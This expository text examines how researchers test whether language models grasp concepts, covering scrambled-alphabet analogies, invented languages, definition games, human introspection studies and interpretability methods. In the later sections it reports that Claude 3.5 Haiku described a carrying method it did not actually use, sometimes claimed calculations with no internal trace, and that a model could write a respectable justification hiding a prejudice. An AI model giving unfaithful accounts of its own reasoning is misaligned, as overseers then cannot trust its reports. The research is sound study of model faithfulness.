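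These models are now old. Newer reasoning models write out long calculations before they answer, which should make carrying nines much easier, and a model that can run programs can use one to calculate the sum. A dispute about letters concerns whether such help would count as showing a grasp of the concept or as getting round the test.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced such puzzles in the 1980s to study analogy using problems that require as little background knowledge as possible. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 outscored the average of 57 university students on most types of these puzzles, and concluded that it could reason by analogy.

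The web contains a lot of text in alphabetical order, so GPT-3 might have been continuing familiar sequences. To find out, Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, told people and GPT-3 to use this alphabet instead:

x y l k w b f z t n, then j r q a h v g m u o, and finally p d i c s e

Suppose that in a new alphabet, n comes straight after t, and s comes straight after c. If b f z t changes to b f z n, the last letter has moved one place forward, so changing p d i c in the same way gives p d i s. GPT-3 did much worse than people on all but one type of change.

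Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more systematically, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols such as punctuation marks. On the simplest puzzles, people were about equally accurate with every alphabet, but three GPT models got worse as the alphabet became stranger. Across all the alphabets, people averaged 75% correct on these puzzles and GPT-4 averaged 45%.

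The difference between people and GPT-3 was smaller on harder puzzles. When the new string also differed in some other way, such as by being longer or in reverse order, people averaged 36% and GPT-3 averaged 33%. People therefore cope easily with strange alphabets only when the puzzles are simple.

Lewis and Mitchell also tested whether the models could identify the letter before or after a given letter in the new alphabets. When the change of alphabet affected the answer, GPT-4 was right every time about the next letter and 97% of the time about the previous one. It seemed to have the skills the puzzles required but still couldn't solve them reliably.

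### Was counting the obstacle?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the scrambled puzzles also test counting. In their view, the solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet, and language models are known to be bad at counting items in a list. A model might therefore recognize the analogy but still answer incorrectly because it gets the positions wrong.

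Researchers gave puzzles in Hodel and West's alphabet to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. It did about as well as people, whereas GPT-4 without programs solved only 21.7% of the puzzles. It wrote the programs without being asked and used them only to look up positions. When the researchers told the same version not to run any programs, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement depended on the programs. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning without running anything helped only a little.

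When asked directly how far apart two letters were in the new alphabet, GPT-4 was right 10.8% of the time for letters no more than two places apart.

Doing about as well as people can still mean getting many puzzles wrong. In an earlier version of the same paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) broke down the mistakes that GPT-4 made with programs on 120 puzzles, 50 of which it got wrong.

| Type of change | Wrong answers out of 20 |
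|---|---|
| Move the last letter forward | 1 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 2 |
| Move the first letter back | 4 |
| Add the next letter | 9 |
| Put the letters in order | 14 |
| Replace a letter that is out of place | 20 |

All nine mistakes in adding a letter came from puzzles where the new letter was two places further on. In those nine, GPT-4 didn't run a program to check the distance and used a distance of one. It ran a program in only one puzzle of that kind, and got the answer right. These results are good evidence for the counting explanation.

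In one puzzle with a new alphabet, x k l y w changes to x y l k w, and the solver has to change h r q a j in the same way. The intended rule is to put the letters in the order of the new alphabet, which gives j r q a h. But swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the example, and that rule gives h a q r j, which counts as wrong. In the published version, 38% of GPT-4's mistakes followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier work.

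Webb and colleagues also checked for contamination, because Hodel and West had put their alphabet online before the training data for this version of GPT-4 ended. Given a new alphabet, the model did as well with programs as it had on the old one. An older version, whose training data ended before Hodel and West's alphabet appeared, did as badly without programs as the newer version had.

Lewis and Mitchell were not persuaded. They argue that solving the puzzle about p d i c only requires seeing that n comes after t and that s comes after c, not knowing that b is the sixth letter of the new alphabet. In their view, the puzzle was meant to test whether a solver understands what "next" means in an unfamiliar order, and converting letters to numbers turns it into a different, more familiar problem. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve strange problems by restating them in familiar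 terms, and that GPT-4 produced the restatement by itself.

The results look contradictory, because Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-4 could name the next letter almost perfectly, while Webb and colleagues found that it could hardly ever give the distance between two letters. The researchers used different versions of GPT-4, which may explain some of the difference, but their checks also covered different steps of the analogy. To solve it, a model has to work out how t and n are related and then apply that relation to c. Webb and colleagues found trouble with the first step. Lewis and Mitchell checked the second, since naming the next letter requires a model to find t in the list and copy what follows it.

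Trouble with the first step may excuse the model, depending on which concept we are testing. If the concept is "change this in the same way", then reading distances off a list is a side task, and it was fair to give GPT-4 a tool for it. If the concept is "next in order", then a model that fails to see that n comes right after t in the list has failed to apply the concept. I think Lewis and Mitchell are right about puzzles where letters move one place, since those require no real counting, and Webb and colleagues have the stronger argument about puzzles where letters move two.

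### Children, adults and secret codes

*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, by Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), is a harder test of the counting explanation. They gave five simple letter puzzles to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models, then repeated the puzzles in the Greek alphabet and in a made-up list of symbols. They told the children that these were secret codes. The table shows average scores.

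| Solver | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o did much better than the children with the ordinary alphabet, but it lost almost half its score when symbols replaced the letters, while the children did equally well with both. A tester who looked only at the alphabet scores would have ranked GPT-4o above an eight-year-old and missed that the children were better at applying the same idea elsewhere.

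Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Llama did well with letters and badly with symbols, as it did on the analogies, so difficulty stepping through a list could explain its results. Claude did about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its analogy score fell from 68% to 46%, so the same difficulty can't fully explain its results. However, neither this check nor Lewis and Mitchell's tested whether a model could work out the relation between two given symbols.

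People and models didn't take quite the same test. People saw Greek letters, while the models saw the letters' names written out. The models received a worked example that the children didn't, but had to answer in at most ten chunks of text, which left no room for intermediate steps. Each alphabet had only five puzzles, so one difficult rule could affect the overall score a lot. The children solved the hardest puzzle, which required moving a letter backwards, only 38% of the time.

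Models can struggle to move backwards even in the normal alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports tests of two small models on puzzles such as changing b c d to a c d. After two examples, both models could usually move the last letter forward in the alphabet. When the first letter had to move backwards, a Gemma model got that letter right only 23.6% of the time, but always got the unchanged last letter right. Scoring only whole answers would have hidden this difference. Gemma may have identified which letter to change but failed to produce the preceding one, or it may have copied the string, which would also leave the last letter correct.

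### When a wrong answer doesn't show a missing concept

In a 2020 article, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that many comparisons of people with machines confuse competence with performance. He recommended giving people and machines similar constraints. For the scrambled alphabet, a tester could make people answer at once, without looking back at the list, or give the models the time and notes that people have.

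Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, found that a large language model handled sentences nested inside other sentences as well as people did, or better, when the prompt included a few examples. Earlier experiments had suggested that people do better than models, but those experiments gave the people instructions and practice and gave the models only the test sentences.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two opposite ways to judge a model unfairly. One is to conclude from a failure that the model lacks an ability, without checking whether something else caused the failure. The other is to dismiss a success because the model used a method that people don't. In the letter dispute, a critic could make the first mistake by ignoring GPT-4's trouble with positions, or the second by saying that running a program doesn't count just because no student would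 do it.

The odds calculation used earlier for passing a test also works for failing one. Suppose a puzzle depends so heavily on counting that a model fails 80% of the time if it has the concept of analogy, and 95% of the time if it lacks it. A failure then multiplies the odds that it has the concept by

0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84

which hardly changes them. If a tool removes the counting, a model with the concept might fail only 10% of the time. A failure would then multiply the odds by 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.11, which would be strong evidence against it.

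But a defender can always think of some obstacle after a failure, and if every such explanation were accepted, no result would count against a model. The counting explanation is credible because Webb and colleagues tested it. They measured the suspected weakness separately, gave the model a tool that removed it, saw the score rise, and showed that the score fell again without the tool. An explanation that nobody has tested in a similar way deserves much less weight.

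The counting explanation also can't account for everything Lewis and Mitchell found. In one task, the solver fills in the missing entry in a three-by-three table of digits, normally the one at the bottom right. When they moved the gap elsewhere, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions. When they replaced the digits with symbols, its score was still 79%, so unfamiliar characters were not the problem here.

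A model trained to continue text may fill in a missing entry more easily when it comes at the end of the table, because the answer is then the next thing to write. If so, a gap elsewhere would be another obstacle unrelated to the table's pattern, but this needs its own experiment. People who want to use the model may not care which explanation is right, since a table with a gap in the middle is an ordinary thing to need help with.

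The order of the answers also affected GPT-4's accuracy. In 18 problems that asked which of two stories was more like a third, GPT-4 was right all 18 times when the correct story came first and 13 times when it came second. People were right 78% of the time in either order. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few stories, but Webb's original data also showed a preference for the first answer. This preference can make the model look better as well as worse, because some of its 18 right answers probably came from favoring the first story rather than from comparing the stories.

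### Languages that exist only as descriptions

Zimmerman and colleagues went further than scrambling an alphabet by asking models to write in invented languages. They described the languages in ordinary English and gave no examples. They avoided rules that require counting or mathematics, because someone can be fluent in a language without being good at either.

They challenged the strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, named after a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. This version holds that superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, explain everything a language model does. If so, a model should do badly when the right answer contains almost no words that normally occur together.

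The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen. They ran Qwen both with and without having it write out its thinking first, and counted each setting as a separate model, for a total of five. Llama had not been through the usual training to follow instructions. Each model produced fifty outputs per rule, from prompts with slightly varied wording. The published results cover seven prompts in three groups.

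In the first group, one prompt asked for an ordinary English story. Another listed letter pairs that are rare in English but still asked for an ordinary story. A third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The table shows the share of the typical story made up of the rare pairs, for the three models whose outputs the researchers had cleaned of surrounding remarks.

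| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, pairs listed in the prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

The outputs depended on what the prompt said the letters were for, except in Llama's case. If the other models had only been copying unusual letters from the prompt, their results in the last two columns would look alike. Llama's stories in the new language contained hardly more of the pairs than the stories it wrote after only being shown them.

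In the second group, models had to follow every verb with an irrelevant extra verb ending in "-qw". In a sentence about a frog jumping into a pond, for example, "jumped" might be followed by "borrowedqw". A second version of the rule required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning to the first. Under that version, all five models produced less similar pairs of verbs, as measured by the distance between the verbs' vectors. This is harder to explain by word patterns, because English verbs that appear together are usually related. But the models also marked fewer verbs correctly under that version.

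In the third and most demanding group, models had to translate between two invented systems using about fifteen rules. In the first system, "-qw" marked the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marked the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future, so copying the endings would change every tense. A still harder version had about seventeen rules, and its correct answer consisted mainly of numbers and punctuation marks and shared no characters with the prompt.

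The researchers scored each translation from 0 to 1 by how many short runs of characters it shared with an answer key. On the harder version, Qwen with thinking typically scored 0.65. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen with thinking occasionally matched the key exactly.

### What counted as following a rule

Zimmerman and colleagues wanted to show that some model can sometimes follow such a rule, so they counted a result in their favour if the outputs moved in the predicted direction, even if the answers weren't perfect. That meant more rare letter pairs in the stories, less similar pairs for the verbs, and translations closer to the key than random strings were.

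Some of these standards are easy to meet. A model could fill a page with the listed letter pairs without inventing a language, and random strings are a weak baseline for judging a translation that may reuse characters from the prompt. The exact translations are much better evidence, because a model is very unlikely to combine fifteen or more rules correctly by accident, and no text on the web would have led it to those particular strings.

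From this they conclude that the models use abstractions, meaning that the content of the instructions guided the output even when familiar patterns favored a different one. They think models can learn such abstractions from the statistics of text, so a model can use statistics and still grasp something of the meaning. The conclusion is reasonable, partly because the view they reject makes such a strong claim. All the results are also compatible with the view that models mix general rules with superficial habits.

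They are careful not to claim that models reason, let alone understand as people do. They looked only at outputs, which can't show what form the abstraction takes inside the model. A failure might mean that the model never represented the rule, or that it represented the rule but couldn't produce the unfamiliar characters. They also point out that a model can have a meaning available without being able to do everything with it that a person can.

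The pattern of failures is also a reason for caution. In a rough comparison, the best predictor of difficulty was whether the output could contain normal English. Writing a story in rare letter pairs has one main rule, but most models did worse on it than on the verb task, which has two or three. The researchers scored the tasks in different ways, so this ranking is tentative. But a person who had fully grasped a rule about tense should still be able to apply it when the endings become punctuation marks, though probably more slowly.

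Qwen's results with and without thinking bear on the argument about competence, because both settings use the same weights. On the hardest translation, Qwen scored no higher than GPT-4o's 0.06 without thinking and 0.65 with it. A tester who had tried only the setting without thinking would have seen fifty poor outputs and no sign that the model could score ten times higher.

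## Does it help to ask the model to state the concept?

Zimmerman and colleagues gave models written rules and checked whether the outputs followed them. A tester can also do the reverse by letting a model sort poems and then asking it what a haiku is. If the answer describes how the model sorts, it is very useful, because it also covers poems that no test contains. The answer "a poem of three lines" would reveal a shortcut that thousands of poems from the anthology could not.

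A tester could ask several different things, though, and each answer needs a different check.

| Question | What a good answer has to do |
|---|---|
| What is a haiku? | Pick out the right poems |
| Why is this poem a haiku? | Give reasons that support the verdict |
| How did you decide that this poem is a haiku? | Describe what actually led to the verdict |

A textbook answer can satisfy the first two questions however the model reached its verdict, and only the last question is about the model itself.

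### Knowing how and knowing that

In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something, such as play chess, from knowing that something is so, such as that Sussex is an English county. He gives the example of a wit who makes good jokes and spots bad ones but can't give a recipe for them. He also describes a boy learning chess, who at first recites the rules as he plays. Later the boy follows them without thinking, and may even lose the ability to recite them. As long as he keeps to the rules, Ryle writes, "we do not care if he cannot also formulate them". *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) applies a version of Ryle's distinction to neural networks.

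Ryle thought practice usually comes first and people extract rules from it later, mainly to teach beginners. Children learn to say "I ran" instead of "I runned" long before they hear of irregular verbs.

Know-how is normally easy to check. You can find out whether a ten-year-old can play chess by playing a game with her. It would be odd to ask what grounds she has for her skill, but it makes sense to ask an astronomer what grounds he has for accepting Newton's law of gravity. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* calls what the astronomer has "knowledge with a rationale" and illustrates it with an example from Leibniz. Ancient peoples had always seen night turn to day within twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to conclude that this happens everywhere, because it doesn't on Nova Zembla, in the Arctic. Seeing more sunrises in Rome would not have exposed the mistake. Astronomical theory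 explains both the rule and its exceptions, and evidence for that theory from tides and pendulums then also supports the corrected rule.

The paper concludes that neural networks have know-how, because they can do things, such as recognising faces, that people also do without knowing how. But it argues that they don't in general provide knowledge with a rationale. When what a network has learned takes the form of 60 million weights, as in an image classifier from 2012, nobody can connect it to a theory.

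The paper acknowledges that research on explaining networks may yet succeed, and that people can sometimes work out what a network relies on by reasoning from its training data. For example, Deep Patient, a network that predicted illnesses from medical records, did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that, because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, the frequency of tests was no guide to who had it. This explanation, which they reached by thinking about the records, suggests that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.

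The argument is more convincing for a whole network than for a single output. Newton's theory gave a rationale for the rule about sunrise without anyone examining the brains of the people who first noticed it. Similarly, a doctor can look for evidence for an opaque network's diagnosis. A language model, unlike an image classifier, can also write a page of reasons on request.

### The demand for reasons

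On Brandom's account, a tester should ask for those reasons, because applying a concept means being responsible for what follows from it. She might ask whether the poem would still be a haiku with an eighth syllable in the middle line. But this demand is much easier for a language model to meet than for Brandom's parrot, because the model's training data contains so many people's inferences about haiku.

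Some decisions need reasons, whichever theory of concepts is right. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* gives the example of a judge, who has to publish a rationale that an appeal court can examine. It also describes a hypothetical network that learns from a company's past hiring choices how to select job applicants. The network could learn old prejudices about race and sex, and without explicit reasons, people might not notice.

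These two cases call for different kinds of reasons. The appeal court checks whether the judge's reasons support the verdict, and it can do that without knowing how the judge reached the verdict. A rejected applicant wants to know what caused the rejection. If a language model rejected her because of a prejudice in its training data and then wrote a respectable justification, the justification could make the prejudice harder to find.

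### What people say about their own reasons

People are not very good at the last question in the table either. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, start from Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". People make fine distinctions without being able to say what they base them on. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people also confidently give reasons that had little to do with what they did.

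In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right nearly four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, almost everyone denied it.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Memorising the related pair raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

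Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach one while holding the other. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most of them soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third reported that his hint had helped. Some had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint instead.

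Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions by using a theory of what would be a plausible reason. If so, an outsider with the same theory should give the same answers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a job applicant's file and judge her. Five details varied, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how each detail had influenced them, while other people, who hadn't seen the file, guessed how such details would influence someone.

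For judgments of intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, so their reports were almost useless, though the two groups still agreed closely. Each correlation covers only five details, so the exact values mean little. Critics who reanalysed the data also argued that the readers did have some access to their own reasoning.

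The studies have other limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they say their evidence can't show that people are never accurate. Some shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that interpreters of the stocking study have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On that view, a shopper might correctly report that she compared the pairs and picked the one that seemed best made, without knowing that its position made it seem so.

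Even with these limits, the studies make it unreasonable to conclude that a model lacks a concept just because it can't explain how it reached a verdict. They also suggest a way to check the explanations it does give. If someone who had never seen the model at work would have guessed the same explanation, it is not evidence that the model has special information about itself.

### The Counterexample Game

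Stating a concept well is a skill in its own right, and philosophers practise it by proposing definitions and looking for counterexamples. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models do the same. Each game began with a simple definition that Drucker, a philosopher, had written, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One copy of a model gave a counterexample, another revised the definition, and they repeated these steps. The instructions ruled out changing the subject, making the definition trivial and merely listing exceptions.

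The games covered twenty concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs, including "game", "weed", "to lie" and "to forgive". Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself six times per concept, for ten rounds each time. In a longer version, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash took random turns for fifty rounds. The models saw the whole history in half the games and only the current definition in the other half.

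A counterexample is valid if the definition wrongly includes or excludes the case, and invalid if the definition handles the case correctly or the case is too confused to judge. One early definition of a game was an activity done for fun. Opus's counterexample was a professional poker player who is stressed and not enjoying himself, and everyone who judged it accepted it. Another definition described neighbours as living in close proximity, and the proposed counterexample was a farming family whose nearest neighbours live two miles away. The judges rejected it because two miles can count as close in the country.

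Opus judged the counterexamples from both versions. To check its judgment, Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students rated sixty counterexamples from the early rounds of Opus's games. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a rater and Opus, Opus had accepted a counterexample that the rater rejected.

Drucker and Mahowald measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

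κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Opus agreed with the majority of the human raters on 68% of the cases. Given how often each said yes, they would have agreed on about 45% by chance, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or 0.42. Kappa between pairs of human raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. Opus was much more lenient than the human raters, but it had a similar idea of which counterexamples were better. In one disagreement, four of the five raters said that children's make-believe with no fixed rules wasn't a game, while Opus said it was, appealing to the views of psychologists and game theorists.

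Over fifty rounds, the definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95 without getting much better. Opus's accuracy ratings rose a little in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while its conciseness ratings fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%, and seeing the history made little difference.

If there were fewer valid counterexamples because the definitions were improving, the accuracy ratings should have kept rising, and they didn't. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that the models were often repairing faults that didn't exist. By Opus's own lenient standard, about four in five of the counterexamples in the mixed games were invalid, yet the next model still had instructions to revise the definition. A philosopher could have replied that the case was not a counterexample.

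The evidence that accuracy stopped improving is weaker than the evidence that length kept growing, because Opus rated the definitions and the human raters judged only the counterexamples. People also did not play the game themselves. Drucker and Mahowald note that philosophers have improved their definitions over long periods, but nobody has measured how well philosophers would do in ten quick rounds, let alone fifty. Some would say the task is impossible for a concept like "game", which was Wittgenstein's example of family resemblance.

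The content of the definitions was also unstable for some concepts. In Opus's games, the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just know facts, appeared and disappeared about four times in ten rounds. For "to forgive", giving up resentment stayed in the definition almost throughout. This difference doesn't show that Opus has a firm concept of forgiving and a confused one of expertise, because the starting definitions weren't its own and nobody checked whether it sorted experts from non-experts by any of the later ones. The game tests how well models criticise and repair a definition, which is a different skill from reporting the concept they use.

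### How Claude adds 36 and 59

To check whether a model describes its own method accurately, a researcher needs independent evidence of that method. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, obtained such evidence by tracing the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One uses approximate values, about 36 and about 60, to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and a memorised fact to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

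When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, its reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method children learn at school. They also traced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same two paths as before.

Anthropic's article for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), explains the mismatch between how the model says it does a sum and how it actually does it by the way the model learned each skill. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written. Nobody had written instructions for doing a sum inside a neural network in one step, so the model developed its own method during training.

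The model's reply is an excellent answer to "How do you add two numbers?" It also justifies the result, since anyone can follow the steps and confirm that the sum is 95, but it is wrong as a report of what the model did. A stranger would have guessed the same explanation, just as Nisbett's outsiders guessed what the readers of the job file would say. Queloz and Beckmann point out that the model can do the sum and explain how to do it, but the two abilities aren't integrated.

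This is one example, and Lindsey and colleagues say the tracing method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even then, they say, it captures only a small part of what happens in the model. The evidence that the two paths exist is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model does nothing like a carry.

Models' accounts of how they reached an answer are sometimes accurate. Anthropic reports that when Claude wrote out its steps for a problem involving the square root of 0.64, researchers found a matching intermediate step inside the model, the square root of 64. But when Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of.

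It also matters whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. Claude explained the sum only after it had answered, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer. If a model writes "carry the 1" first, it predicts the rest of the text partly from those words, so they can affect the result. A tester could change the written 1 to a 2 and see whether the answer changes.

### When a definition is evidence

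A correct definition of a familiar concept is weak evidence about how a model applies that concept. Mancoridis and colleagues found that the models they tested defined concepts correctly 94% of the time but still often misapplied them. For example, a model might recite "five, seven, five" as the definition of a haiku whether it identifies haiku by counting syllables or by counting lines.

An unusual definition can give a tester more information. Suppose a model says that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, then accepts poems with that pattern and rejects ordinary haiku. It is unlikely to have copied the mistake from a textbook, and its verdicts would be unlikely to match its definition if the two were unrelated. The same applies to rules that a model has to work out for itself. In a grid puzzle, Claude gave an odd rule about picking the second smallest of the rarest digits. This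 was good evidence of what Claude was doing, because the rule fitted the answer and no one would have guessed it.

If the model states a correct definition, the tester needs cases where that definition and a likely shortcut give different answers, such as haiku printed on one line, to check whether the model uses it. She still relies on outputs, but she can use the definition to choose which ones to collect. Giving the model a new definition and testing whether its outputs match would be less useful, because that shows that the model can follow a definition, not which one it was following before.

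A model's failure to define a concept is weak evidence that it lacks the concept when people who have the concept can't define it either. The failure matters more if the model's job includes stating the concept. For example, a school that wants an AI tutor to teach haiku needs clear and correct explanations, and it can judge them on their merits even if the tutor recognises haiku in a different way from the one it explains.

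Sometimes a definition and the model's real method give the same answer in nearly every case. For example, carrying the 1 and combining an estimate with a last digit both give 95. The two methods agree on every sum that the model gets right, so only its mistakes could show which one it used. Forgetting to carry gives 85, whereas a bad estimate with the right last digit could give either 85 or 105.

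## What does examining the model's internals add?

A researcher who can record the activity inside a network can learn how it adds even when its answers are correct. Lindsey and colleagues found the two paths a model uses to add 36 and 59 while it was giving the right answer. Similarly, Block's imaginary conversation machine gives faultless replies, but anyone who opened it would find the stored list they come from.

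The researcher can try to detect a concept in the network's activity, trace which parts of the activity lead to an output, or change the activity and see whether the output changes. The evidence gets stronger in that order. A layer can carry information about haiku that has no effect on the network's output, so finding that information is weaker evidence than finding that the output depends on it.

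### Reading a concept with a probe

To look for the haiku concept, a researcher shows the network a few hundred poems, half of them haiku, and records one layer's activity vector for each. She then trains a probe, a very simple classifier that receives only these vectors. The usual kind calculates

s = w<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>d</sub>h<sub>d</sub> + b

where the h's are the numbers in the vector and the w's and b are adjustable weights. If s is above zero, the probe's verdict is "haiku".

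She has to score the probe on poems it wasn't trained on. If she has 200 poems and each vector contains 4,096 numbers, the probe has far more weights than training examples, so it can almost always sort its training poems perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. A good score on new poems shows that the layer carries information that separates these haiku from these other poems. But like any held-out score, it covers only poems from the same source.

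Räz reviews one version, called testing with concept activation vectors. The researcher supplies examples of a concept and random counterexamples, and finds the boundary that best separates their activation vectors in one layer of the network. The direction perpendicular to this boundary represents the concept in that layer. The researcher can then measure how closely this direction lines up with one of the network's output classes. Simple concepts such as colours are already easy to detect in early layers, while more complex ones become easier to detect in later layers.

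If all her haiku come from the anthology, the direction she finds may just represent three-line layout. When a method chooses from a fixed list of concepts, even the best match can be wrong if the network's own category isn't on the list. Some units also respond to things with nothing obvious in common, such as cats and cars.

Räz recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses. In a preprint of the same work, *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (2022), he cites a slogan from population biology, "truth is at the intersection of independent lies". He also recommends using artificial data. For example, the researcher could write poems in which layout varies independently of syllables and seasons, and see which of these the probe follows. Artificial data helps only with alternatives she has thought of, and thinking of them is also the main difficulty in designing output tests.

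Even if a probe finds the right concept, the network may not use it. Likewise, the vectors grouped grid puzzles by action, but the network may not have used that information.

### Tracing a diagnosis

Tracing goes further by following the computation from the prompt to the output. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a medical example from Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answer was "visual disturbances", followed by excess protein in the urine.

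Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention. The model could have reached the same answer in two ways. It might have identified the disease and then recalled its other signs, or it might have gone straight from words such as "headache" and "30 weeks" to "visual disturbances" because they often occur together in medical writing.

Most single units in a language model respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers first trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate parts of the model's computation. Its units, called features, replace the model's own. Only a few features are active at once, and people can usually say what each one responds to. The researchers then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones and drew these contributions as lines on a graph. The graph started with millions of lines,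 and they removed most of them while trying to preserve the bulk of the computation.

In the pruned graph, features for the patient's condition led to a group of features for preeclampsia, which led to features for other signs of preeclampsia. Features for an alternative diagnosis, a biliary disorder, were also active.

A graph of this kind is only approximate, and whatever the replacement units fail to reproduce goes into "error" terms that nobody can interpret. The researchers therefore also suppressed the preeclampsia feature, and the model's leading recommendation changed to asking about decreased appetite, a sign of biliary disease.

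The new answer fitted the rival diagnosis, which is good evidence that the original recommendation depended on preeclampsia. A nonsensical answer would have shown much less, because damage to any heavily used part of a network might produce one. The result is weaker evidence that the model grasps the disease. Textbooks list visual disturbances as a sign of preeclampsia, so a student who had memorised the list could take the same two steps without knowing what causes the disease or the disturbances.

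### Adding on a circle

Each link in the diagnosis concerns one disease. Finding a procedure that works the same way on every case would support much wider predictions. The standard example is a small network that adds numbers.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which totals start again from zero at 113, as a clock does at 12. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest, and it eventually got nearly all of those right.

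*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the network's method, which adds angles on a circle, with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a line. On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so adding 8 and 6 means adding 240 and 180 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, and because a full turn of 360 degrees returns to the start, this is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

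In the network, the number a becomes the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number that sets how fast the angle turns as a increases. The network then combines the two inputs in the way that these rules describe:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

Finally, it scores every possible answer c by adding up

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

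for several values of k. If c is the right answer, the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1, the highest possible value.

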